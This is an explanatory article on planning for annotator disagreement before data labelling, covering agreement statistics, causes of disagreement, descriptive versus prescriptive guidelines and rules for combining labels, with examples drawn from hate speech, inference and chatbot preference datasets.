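# Planning for annotator disagreement before data labelling begins

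## Why annotators disagree, and why to plan for it

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching judgements to raw material so that engineers can use them to train or test an AI system. For instance, an annotator reads a comment and marks it "offensive" or "not offensive". Annotators often label the same comment differently. A team that plans for this before labelling begins can choose which differences it wants in its data and remove some of the confusion that causes the rest.

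Five crowd workers disagreed about whether a tweet was offensive. Its author was aghast at something Donald Trump had retweeted, and it ended "Please anonymous take them out". We can only guess why the workers disagreed. One annotator might read "take them out" as a call for violence and mark the tweet offensive. Another might think of Anonymous, the hacker collective, and see only a plea to embarrass somebody online. A third might not know who "them" is and pick a label anyway, while a fourth might like Trump and resent the tone. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) sorted 2,574 such contested tweets by probable cause of disagreement. They attributed this one to missing context, because "this" and "them" refer to things outside the tweet, but they were also inferring the cause from the text.

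### How labelling works

In most labelling projects, the team collects items, such as comments, images or pairs of chatbot replies, and writes guidelines that define the labels. Several annotators then label each item independently. The team usually reduces their answers to one label per item, most simply by majority vote, which keeps the label that most annotators chose and discards the others.

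In HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, three annotators marked each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. If two say "offensive" and one says "hate speech", the majority label is "offensive", and in the finished data that post looks the same as one on which all three agreed. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 posts in HateXplain's training set.

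### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which annotators give the same label. This overstates how reliably they agree, because two people who label at random will still agree some of the time, and more often if both use one label for nearly everything. Researchers therefore prefer measures that correct for chance, and the best known for two annotators is Cohen's kappa.

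Suppose two annotators each answer yes or no for the same 100 comments:

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First annotator: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 comments, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each of them says yes 30% of the time. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would say yes on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the comments and both would say no on 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, which makes a chance agreement of 0.58. Kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was available beyond chance:

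κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the annotators agree less often than they would by chance.

The correction for chance can be large. In *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two annotators judged whether a crowd-written note adding context to one social media post also applied to a new post. They agreed on 74.2% of 186 pairs, not far below the 80% in the example. But each chose "applicable" about three quarters of the time, so chance alone would have produced roughly 63% agreement, and kappa was only 0.297.

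Cohen's kappa handles two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more, provided every item has the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible still: it copes with any number of annotators, with gaps in the data and with ordered scales on which a near miss should count for less than a wide one. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

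For the 100 comments, observed disagreement is 0.20 and expected disagreement is about 0.42, so alpha is about 0.53, close to kappa. The small difference comes from alpha's correction for sample size. Verbal grades such as "fair" and "substantial" often accompany these numbers, but James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that researchers do not agree on the thresholds.

A low kappa does not identify the cause of disagreement. The twenty disagreements in the table could come from slips of the finger, one badly worded definition, or a dialect that only one of the annotators speaks, and kappa would be 0.52 in all three cases.

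Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women social media users about posts containing slurs that parts of their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement was low, with alpha ranging from 0.06 to 0.21 depending on the slur. Interviews with seven of the annotators suggested that they disagreed partly because of their personal histories, and the posts often didn't show who was speaking or what they intended.

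Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Keyword*, had two annotators sort 1,000 Arabic posts containing the word *qalaq* ("anxiety" or "worry") by how the word was used, and got a kappa of 0.378. Some of the disagreement came from the guidelines. The rules for the leftover category mentioned news reports, and "Sociopolitical Anxiety" covered concern about political events, so a news item about a worried minister could go in either. One annotator used "Sociopolitical Anxiety" 120 times and the other 229 times. The overlap doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though, because merging the two categories raises kappa only to 0.403.

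High agreement also warrants some suspicion, because it measures consistency, and two people can misread an instruction in the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues also reviewed the 511 posts on which their annotators had agreed, and changed the label on 120 of them. The reviewers moved 57 of these from the leftover category to "Sociopolitical Anxiety" under the news-report rule. The reviewers' labels are not definitive either, since a further annotator, working from the written guidelines, matched them on only 60.5% of a sample of 200 posts.

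### Three sources of disagreement

If the number does not show why annotators disagree, a team needs another way to think about the causes. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, groups them under three sources.

- **Data**: the items themselves. A post may be garbled, cut off from its thread or open to two readings, or the text may not contain enough to settle the question.
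- **Task**: how the team asks for the label. This takes in the wording of the guidelines, the answer options, the layout of the screen, the order of the items, and the tiredness that a long session produces.
- **Annotator**: the people. They differ in stable personal leanings and in what their background has taught them to notice, and they also make mistakes.

Xu and Jurgens add a second distinction, between systematic and random variation. Systematic variation follows a pattern that would recur if the work were repeated, so a model could in principle learn it. Random variation is noise. Sandri and colleagues examined tweets that included "2nd wave about to be a bitch". An annotator who objects to all swearing will mark this tweet offensive, along with every other tweet like it. Somebody also marked "In a singular voice, art across the world.." offensive, and the only sensible explanation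 is a slip. Both labels come from the annotator, but only the first reflects how a person reads. An earlier scheme, *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), has four headings for online toxicity: differences between raters, problems with the text, unclear task descriptions and "true" randomness. It seems better to treat randomness as a separate question than as a fourth heading, since the same annotator can produce both kinds of variation.

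The sources also interact. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example "Had to remind him to toast the sandwich", which most annotators labelled negative and a minority neutral. Nobody would hesitate over whether the sentence mentions food, but its sentiment is harder to label because the speaker states no feeling and the reader has to infer the annoyance. The sentence's ambiguity therefore matters for only one of the two questions. A guideline on whether to label implied feelings would probably settle much of the disagreement.

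How much each source contributes depends on the task. In the tweets that Sandri and colleagues sorted, the annotators' own sensibilities were the main cause of 1,699 of the 2,574 disagreements. Ambiguity was the main cause of 503, missing information of 360 and careless labelling of 12. About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause. The low figure for careless labelling can't be assumed to hold in other projects, because the original dataset had strict checks to exclude poor workers. The causes are also uncertain. A linguist assigned them by reading the tweets, and when a second linguist classified 200 of the tweets, the kappa between the two was 0.591.

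### From error to information

For a long time, the usual approach was to treat annotator disagreement as error. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes the assumptions behind this approach: that each item has one true label, that annotators are imperfect instruments for finding it, and that combining several annotators' labels cancels out their mistakes. On this view, a dissenter is careless, untrained or biased.

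Fleisig and colleagues argue that the word "bias" has caused some of the trouble. An annotator whose labels are far from the group average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. If that annotator is the only one who belongs to the community the comment is about, the average may reflect prejudice instead.

The newer view, which its supporters call perspectivism, treats variation between annotators as information about how people read the items. Some of the support for this view comes from tasks that look factual. Annotators disagree about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird", and about whether one sentence follows from another. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that hiring more workers does not remove this second kind of disagreement. If annotators were only making random errors about a single right answer,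 adding more of them should help.

HateXplain offers a more direct test, because its annotators also highlighted the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts where the annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive" and nobody chose "normal". These made up 42.6% of the contested posts in the test portion. For each pair of annotators with different labels, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The result was above one half for 58.2% of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted identical words. This looks much more like people weighing the same evidence and reaching different judgements than like inattentive reading.

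The older view that disagreement is error is still partly right. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, 13 of the 48 initial disagreements came from reading or attention errors, such as overlooking a keyword, rather than from differences in perspective. Deng and colleagues, who favour modelling each annotator separately, concede that there is no easy way to tell a mistake from a subjective choice. They give the example of five annotators who compared two short texts for funniness. Two preferred the first, one preferred the second and two called it a tie. The single vote for the second text could reflect that annotator's sense of humour or a misclick. The label is the same either way, so a team that keeps every label also keeps the mistakes.

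### What to settle before labelling begins

Fleisig and colleagues make recommendations for every stage of the labelling process, and the ones for the stage before it starts fill a single paragraph. If the team has decided what disagreement it will accept, it should state the bounds explicitly. Their illustration is a painting of a bird, for which "painting" and "bird" are both reasonable labels and "cat" is not. (The bounds will be wide in descriptive annotation, which asks for annotators' own views, and narrow in prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply the team's.)

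The team should consider the likely axes of disagreement for its task, meaning the ways it expects labels to differ. Fleisig and colleagues name linguistic and sociocultural differences, ambiguous labels and differences of opinion. The team should also ask who or what the data is for. A filter for a teenagers' forum and a survey of what Americans find rude could use the same tweets but would need different annotators and probably different bounds.

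For the tweet about Trump, the team might look through some raw tweets and notice that many refer to posts the annotator cannot see, some contain threats that may be jokes, and nearly all are political. The missing posts cause confusion, which the team could reduce by showing them to annotators. For threats that may be jokes, the team has to decide whether to set a rule in the guidelines or accept both answers. The team may well want to keep disagreements that come from politics, in which case it needs annotators of differing politics and a record of who they are.

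All this comes from a position paper by Fleisig and colleagues, who argue from other people's findings and did not compare planned projects with unplanned ones. The case for planning early rests mainly on what a team cannot recover later, which research on disagreement has tended to neglect. Xu and Jurgens observe that the literature they survey often treats disagreement as a property of a finished dataset, when it partly results from task design.

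Some disagreement can be resolved after labelling. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in their conversational context, the annotators reviewed their own English labels, corrected their errors and explained the remaining differences. Before the review, they had all given the same answer on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. Once they had set aside errors, and cases where they accepted all the differing answers as correct, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. But the review required the original annotators, who for English were experts and still available, and it was so laborious that it covered only 47 of 499 comments.

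Disagreement is harder to explain when the annotators can't be consulted. Muhumuza and colleagues showed that HateXplain's annotators drew the line between offence and hatred in different places. They could not tell whether culture or individual temperament was the cause, because the dataset has no demographic details. With only three labels per post, they also could not rule out that a lone dissenter had misread the post. Existing documentation templates ask for demographic details, but these can't be reported if nobody collected them.

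Changing the training method did not make classifiers accurate on contested posts either. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one classifier on majority labels, one on the proportions of votes and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. All three scored 80% or a little more on unanimous posts and between 54% and 58% on contested ones. Part of that drop would appear with any model, since no single answer to a contested post would satisfy all its annotators. Still, the classifier with separate outputs did worst on the contested posts, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to deal with disagreement at the modelling stage.

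Answer options are just as hard to add afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues called their leftover category "Not interpretable", but it had to hold advertisements and other readable posts as well as unintelligible ones. The first annotator put 380 posts there and the second 296. The team has since defined four subtypes, including one for posts with too little context, but the first-round labels don't show which subtype an annotator had in mind. No one recorded reasons when the reviewers settled the 489 disagreements, so the team can report which labels changed but not why. Filling in a column for reasons would have taken the reviewers a few seconds per post.

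The worst case is a group with no annotators at all, because the only remedy is to recruit members of that group and label the items again. If a team has labels from a few members, it can give those labels more weight or at least report them separately. However, Chance and colleagues found low agreement within communities, so a few members may not represent the whole group.

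## Deciding which disagreements to keep

A team has to know what the labels are for before it can decide which disagreements it wants to keep. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) sets out a way of writing definitions for particular tasks. The first step in every labelling project is to ask how people will use the system trained on the labels.

A social media company and a researcher could use the same posts but would need different labels. The company wants to remove posts its policy forbids, so it needs annotators to apply the policy, including the parts they disagree with. If two annotators label a post differently, somebody has misread the policy or the policy is unclear. The researcher wants to know what people find hateful, so the annotators need to give their own opinions, and a disagreement is a finding.

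*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the approach the researcher needs descriptive annotation and the one the company needs prescriptive annotation. Röttger and colleagues don't think either is better in general, but they object to datasets built without choosing between them. Some annotators will then follow the definition and others their own feelings, and nobody can tell afterwards what a label means. When they placed 11 English datasets of abusive language on a range between the two approaches, two datasets fitted neither. One of these gave annotators 11 criteria for hate speech, including whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag. This criterion looks like a rule, but annotators have to rely on their own opinion to apply it.

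### Benefits and costs of each approach

Descriptive annotation works like a detailed opinion survey. It can show which groups read a text differently. For example, Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. It can also separate contested items from settled ones. In a study of eight countries, people disagreed widely about how harmful sexually explicit language is, but people in every country rated support for mass murder as very harmful.

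Collecting annotators' opinions also raises the problems of running a survey. The team must decide whose opinions it wants and then find enough of those people. A representative picture of opinion on each item requires dozens or hundreds of annotators. One toxicity study used 641, but for only 15 items. Because errors are hard to tell from honest opinions, kappa no longer measures the quality of the work and at best measures how much opinions differ.

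With prescriptive annotation, the team can specify how a model should behave and treat each disagreement as a fault to trace. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them. The main difficulty is writing the guidelines, which should ideally settle every item but never quite do. Facebook's guidelines were 300 pages long when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. Annotators need training and time to look things up, and they must use their own judgement where the guidelines have gaps. Somebody must also choose the one view to encode, and may overlook minorities.

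*SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), a competition in detecting online sexism, gives an idea of the work involved. Its organisers wrote guidelines with definitions, examples and edge cases, and trained 19 annotators who had passed a difficult 200-item screening test. Three annotators labelled each item. If they disagreed on whether it was sexist, an expert decided.

### Testing the two approaches

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They recruited 60 UK workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and randomly assigned them to three groups of ten men and ten women. All 60 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The team took the posts from an existing hate speech dataset, choosing only those on which the original three annotators had split two to one. Half of the posts had a "hateful" majority.

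| Group | Question | Other instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Ignore what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Ignore personal feelings; follow detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

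The definition for the control group was that a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets either a protected group or people for belonging to one.

Detailed guidelines made labels much more consistent, but a short definition did not. The control group also disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group, which suggests that people with only a short definition mostly go by their own views. The cause is slightly uncertain because the control group's prompt, as printed, lacks the request to ignore personal feelings, so the prescriptive group received both that request and the detailed guidelines. It would be surprising if that one sentence explained most of the difference.

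We can't tell from the experiment whether the consistent labels were right or fair, because twenty people who carefully apply a bad definition will also agree with each other. And because annotators had already disagreed on every post, the figures don't apply to an ordinary mix of posts, many of which would be easy to label.

The result for short definitions is consistent with an earlier study. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked two groups of internet users about messages on the European refugee crisis and showed only one group a definition of hate speech. That group's opinions moved partly towards the definition, but their labels were no more reliable than the other group's.

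Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, nearly repeated Röttger and colleagues' comparison of descriptive and prescriptive labelling, on 400 tweets from the dataset they had used. Two students who simply judged whether each tweet was toxic or offensive agreed on 76.5% (kappa 0.52). Two others, trained to apply written criteria, agreed on 92.5% (kappa 0.75). Each condition had only two people, and only one pair included a marketing student, so some of the gain may have come from differences between the annotators.

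Hou's criteria also changed which tweets counted as toxic. Kappa between one annotator from each pair is only 0.29 to 0.40, lower than between the two students who had no criteria. Under the criteria, a tweet is toxic only if it is aggressive and explicitly aimed at somebody else. This excludes casual swearing and much harmless slang, as Hou intended. But careful annotators would also consistently label an ironic insult that names nobody as non-toxic.

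The most serious challenge comes from Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026). For *What Majority Labels Hide*, they collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled that dialect's comments for sexism. The detailed guidelines described eight types of sexism and five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist, and set similar sexist and non-sexist comments side by side. Even so, kappa was only 0.53, and the annotators split on 34.1% of comments.

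Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that the annotators set different thresholds for unclear comments. The definition left room for this, since it covered any comment that "reinforces stereotypes" about women. Carelessness doesn't explain the split. Each annotator got at least 95% of the hidden test comments right, though these were clear cases, and on average they repeated their earlier label on 93.4% of comments they saw twice. Detailed guidelines can make annotators consistent, but length and examples aren't enough if the words that decide the label still call for personal judgement.

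### Setting the bounds

Many projects need both the prescriptive and descriptive approaches. For the painting of a bird, the team is prescriptive when it rules out "cat" and descriptive when it accepts both "painting" and "bird". The bound of acceptable disagreement separates the labels the team accepts from those it rules out.

*GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, sets a limit of this kind. Annotators label each comment's stance. They mark benevolent sexism, which flatters women while confining them to a role, as negative despite its friendly tone, and they do the same for comments with both positive and negative content. These rules settle two questions on which annotators could easily have disagreed. The team also kept the individual labels because it expected people's beliefs to affect the remaining cases.

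To write a bound for a contested label, it helps to start from a type of item that will cause trouble. Suppose a team is labelling comments as sexist or not, for a tool that sends comments to human moderators. Bazaid and Zubiaga mention religious prescriptions about women's dress as something annotators may dispute. "Use your judgement with religious comments" would be no help to anyone. The team could write this instead:

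- **Must be "sexist":** a comment that insults women for how they dress or justifies harming them, even if it cites religion.
- **Must be "not sexist":** a comment that only reports what a religion teaches, or describes what somebody wore.
- **Either label is acceptable:** a comment that advises women in general to dress modestly, with no insult or threat.
- **What we do with the labels:** we keep every label on comments of the third kind, and review any label that breaks the first two rules as a possible mistake.

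With these rules, the team knows how to handle a two-to-one split before it sees one. Critics can also challenge the rules while they are still easy to change. For example, someone who thinks that telling women to cover up is always sexist can object to the third rule.

If the team doesn't write down a bound, the annotators who happen to be available will set it. One of Bazaid and Zubiaga's Moroccan annotators called 33.2% of comments sexist and another called 55.3% sexist, so panels of people like one or the other would have produced very different datasets. The bound can even move within one dataset. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different annotators. Most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second do not, so only one of the sentences is labelled hate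 speech. Fleisig and colleagues add that people can hardly contest such a bound, because nobody can say exactly where it is.

Sometimes annotators disagree because of the labels themselves. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) offers a diagnostic for choosing between tightening the guidelines, redrawing the distinction between labels, and recording several perspectives. If annotators still can't tell "offensive" from "hateful" after several attempts at a rule, merging the two labels may be better than writing a longer rule.

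### How much discretion annotators have

A team that intends to give annotators little freedom may accidentally give them a lot. *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) argues that this mismatch causes many of the problems that researchers blame on careless workers. In one example, a team asks for "a good output from a chatbot" without explaining further. The annotators have to guess what the team means by "good", and better annotators would guess more accurately but still be guessing.

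The opposite mismatch can also occur, when designers want variety and get too little. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the designers wanted varied questions and told annotators to use their own words. But every paragraph came from a Wikipedia article, and annotators had little reason to be inventive, so many questions followed the same patterns. Zhu and Rzeszotarski support their argument with four case studies but haven't measured how often such mismatches occur. Planners can still easily follow their advice to go through the draft instructions and ask what an annotator remains free to decide.

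In preference data, where annotators choose the better of two chatbot replies, nearly everything is often left to the annotator's judgement. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure this freedom in two public datasets. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had the language model GPT-4o judge which reply each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs, so the annotator had to decide which mattered more. When at least one principle favoured a reply and none opposed it, annotators still chose the other reply 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and between 14% and 20% of the time in a dataset from Peking University.

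These figures are not error rates, because the principles came from a separate project, nobody had asked the annotators to follow them, and GPT-4o may have misread them. But they suggest that a team can't assume annotators share principles it hasn't stated. Stating them helps only partly. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" don't settle how to trade one against the other in a borderline case. Buyl and colleagues add that more specific principles may conflict less often only because they apply to fewer pairs. Some discretion will remain, so the team has to consider who exercises it.

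### Whose judgement counts

Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" labelling, which counts everyone's view equally, to "expert-driven" labelling, which asks only people with relevant knowledge. X-rays need expert labellers, but every member of an online community has a claim to be heard on its rules.

Giving every annotator an equal vote doesn't account for differences in how much they know about an item or how much a model's decisions affect them. The available pool also differs from the public. Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, for example, are disproportionately white and young, so giving each worker one vote underrepresents Americans who are older or not white.

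Experts need not have formal training. Fleisig and colleagues count lived experience as expertise, and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets that illustrates why. Annotators from the communities discussed in the tweets drew on their own experience and gave different labels from graduate students. Such annotators would be rare on an ordinary crowdsourcing site, and the majority would nearly always outvote them.

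Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue for giving particular attention to members of the group that a statement targets, because the harm falls on them and they probably know most about it. They built a model that predicts which group a text targets and how annotators from that group would rate it. Adding annotators' demographic details and survey answers cut the average error in predicting one person's rating from 0.88 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 4. That is a useful improvement, but the predictions are still guesses at what people would say, and the model needs some of their ratings to learn from.

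Relying on experts has its own difficulties. Somebody has to pick them, and Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, note that the "expert" who settles disagreements is often one of the study's authors. People with lived experience also disagree with each other, as the low agreement within communities over reclaimed slurs showed. And if only members of a targeted group can label abuse of that group, they have to read all of it. Fleisig and colleagues warn that they may bear this burden without getting better service in return.

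Part of the choice depends on what the team thinks annotators are there to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles in preference data. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide on the public's behalf, rather like a small legislature. Each role calls for a different design:

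| What annotators do | Whom to recruit | Is high agreement a good sign? | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Yes | Usually one label |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Yes | Usually one label |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not necessarily | Share of votes |
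| Decide for the public | A random, representative group | Not necessarily | Depends on what is fair; majority vote is a common starting point |

OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, to their own preferences, and they selected labellers partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' labels. Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement, which is closer to collecting evidence of the crowdworkers' own views.

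Coyne finds some confusion in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches. OpenAI told annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but an annotator could reasonably wonder whose standard to apply. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers in a chat channel, so the researchers' views could influence the labels. Coyne suggests that such confusion partly explains the low agreement common in preference data, but did not test this.

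Authority is the hardest role to defend for annotators, because they work for the designers and the public never chose them. Coyne replies that organisations can commit to following decisions made independently, as governments do with independent agencies. That works only if the company accepts answers it dislikes. A company that says the public decided, but removes annotators who disagree with its staff, still controls the decisions while appearing to share the blame for them.

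One project may need several of these roles. Coyne would let designers decide a chatbot's tone, ask knowledgeable people whether a medicine dose is correct, consult the community on whether song lyrics are offensive, and leave political controversies to a representative group. Asking annotators "which reply is better?" combines these four kinds of judgment into one label.

### Choosing how to combine the labels

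The rule for combining labels is best chosen before labelling begins, because it determines which disagreements remain in the final dataset. Teams often leave this choice until the data has been collected.

Suppose three annotators label each item and one person in five would give a different answer from the rest. The chance that at least two of the three come from that fifth is:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

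If one in five annotators disagrees with the rest, majority vote cuts the minority's share of the labels from 20% to about 10%. That means fewer errors if the minority is mistaken, but less representation of a different view if the minority holds one. The team can only judge whether the reduction is good by considering what the data is for.

Prabhakaran and colleagues studied whose views majority labels leave out. For eight labelling tasks, they compared each annotator's labels with the majority label on the same items. For "disgust" in a dataset of emotions, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority, as did more than 450 of 1,481 for sentiment. Some of these annotators may have done poor work, but agreement also differed by race in the sentiment data, the only set with demographic details. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators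 0.37. The gap is statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.27). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

A label distribution records the share of votes each label received, but not who cast them. If ten comments all split two to one, the same annotator may have dissented every time, which would look like a consistent view, or ten different annotators may have dissented once each, which would look more like slips. The distributions would be identical in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires individual labels with a code for each annotator, and each annotator must label enough items for a pattern to show.

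These choices have a modest effect on how well models perform. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained models with a separate output for each annotator and matched or beat majority-label training on seven tasks. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared majority labels, distributions and individual labels on 1,347 test comments. Scores for predicting the majority label rose only slightly, from 0.765 with majority labels to 0.774 with either alternative. The gap between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes shrank from about 25 percentage points with majority labels to 23 with distributions and 22 with individual labels. Training on distributions brought models closer to the annotators on contested comments but took them further away on unanimous ones, and no method reliably identified which comments people would dispute. Given these results and the poor ones on contested HateXplain posts,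 better accuracy is a weak reason to keep individual labels, and knowing whose views are in the data is a stronger one.

Majority vote remains the most common choice. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 that used a simple majority, 27 that brought in extra annotators to settle disagreements and eight that held meetings. A single final label makes sense for prescriptive data but works against the purpose of descriptive data. Storing the individual labels is safer in both cases, because a team can later calculate a majority or a distribution from them but can't recover them from either.

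A team that does want a single label should also decide what happens when there is no majority. With three annotators and more than two categories, each annotator may choose a different one. In *GENDIS*, this kind of disagreement left 362 comments without an agreed category at the second level of labelling. The team kept them in the dataset and marked them as having no majority.

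## Finding ambiguity in the items and the labels

Once a team has decided which disagreements it would accept, it can look for the ones that are likely to occur. This takes only a sample of raw items and the draft list of labels. Two members read the same items separately and write down every label that a careful person might give each one, and why. Then, for each pair of labels, they try to invent an item that fits both. Finally, they try to invent items that fit none of the labels on the list. Twelve labels make 66 pairs, but most pairs are so distinct that each takes only a few seconds to check.

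The team can stop reading items when they no longer find new kinds of problem. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) found ten causes of disagreement in their first 400 items and no new ones in the next 110.

The problems are mostly of four kinds. A text may have two readings, or leave out something the annotator needs to know. The labels may overlap or leave gaps. Or a single criterion, such as "helpful", may name several qualities at once. (Dialect and translation can add readings that nobody on the team would notice.)

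### Text with two readings

Even in a task that seems factual, such as natural language inference, ambiguous wording can divide annotators. They read one sentence, the premise, and decide whether a second, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. In one of Jiang and de Marneffe's examples, the premise is that a park dates from 1935 and "was given Corbett's name after India became independent". The hypothesis is "The park used to be named after Corbett." Of 100 annotators, 36 answered that the hypothesis follows, 30 that it contradicts the premise and 34 that it does neither. "Used to" may mean only that the park once had the name, or also that it has since lost it.

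Such splits often reflect more than random error. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked 50 people about each of 500 sentence pairs, using a slider from definitely false to definitely true. If people were making random errors about one right answer, their judgements should form a single cluster. After removing unreliable workers, they found that most pairs did have just one cluster, but 20% had a substantial second one. Allowing for extra clusters also generally improved predictions of held-out judgements, so the pattern was not an accident of the sample. One dispute was over whether "swatting" something is always forceful.

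For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five annotators label each of 225 pairs, and at least one annotator dissented on 120 of them. All 225 pairs had the label "neither" in an older dataset, so the share may be different for other material. Annotators were fairly confident even when they disagreed, averaging 4.7 out of 6 on pairs that split three to two, compared with 5.4 on unanimous pairs. A team therefore can't rely on annotators to flag ambiguous items, because someone who has noticed only one reading has little reason to feel unsure.

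If an ambiguous phrase recurs, the guidelines can specify which meaning applies. For one-off cases, the team can accept every label that fits a reasonable reading. Jiang and de Marneffe trained one model to predict all the labels that applied to an item and another to mark disputed items as "complicated". The first model was better at recovering the possible interpretations, and its output also showed which labels were in dispute.

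Some disagreements look like the result of double meanings but arise because annotators differ over how sure they must be. In one item, somebody says "It's absurd but I can't help it" and Sir James nods. Asked whether it follows that Sir James thinks it's absurd, 63 annotators answered yes and 35 answered neither yes nor no. They probably all understood the nod in the same way, but some needed to be surer before answering yes. This was the most common cause of disagreement in Jiang and de Marneffe's first round. It was the only cause for 29% of the items they could explain, compared with 17% for the meaning of a word.

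Here the guidelines need to set a level of certainty, with examples that meet it and examples that fall short. The word "definitely" isn't enough. Riedler and colleagues told annotators that a hypothesis follows only if it is "definitely true", but when the premise described a dog playing with a football, two of the five annotators accepted the hypothesis that the dog was happy.

Searching for ambiguities before the pilot will also turn up some that hardly matter. Strictly speaking, "Technological advances generally come in waves" doesn't establish that advances in electronics do, but 82 of 100 annotators answered that it follows. It makes sense to list such cases and wait for the pilot before writing rules for them.

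### Missing context

In a transcribed conversation, a speaker complains that a place isn't large enough and adds that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there". Three annotators judged that "It doesn't hold many people" follows from this, and two judged that it contradicts it. The speaker never names the place, though a mention of a player striking somebody out suggests a baseball stadium. Annotators who knew that would have something to compare 40,000 with, but they might still disagree about how many people is "many" for a stadium.

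Giving annotators more context to resolve an ambiguity can increase their disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people to judge pairs such as "boating" and "picnicking" as single words, then within sentences, then with a whole paragraph as the premise. The variance of the judgements rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. They call this result exploratory, since longer texts are more tiring and some of the extra variation may be carelessness. The evidence that the judgements formed separate clusters also grew from words to sentences, which carelessness wouldn't easily explain, but it did not grow significantly from sentences to paragraphs. They suggest that people share a default interpretation of a bare word, while a longer text gives them more to interpret.

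Riedler and colleagues tried a different kind of context. Their premises were originally captions for photographs, so they could replace each caption with its photograph and put the same hypothesis to the same five annotators. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, and the average hardly changed. For the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog", all five answered that "A hunter is posing with his dog" neither follows nor conflicts. With the photograph, two kept that answer, two called the hypothesis false because the man was shooting rather than posing, and one called it true because he was hunting. The picture helped with one question and raised another. (Annotators always saw the caption first, which may have influenced their second answers.)

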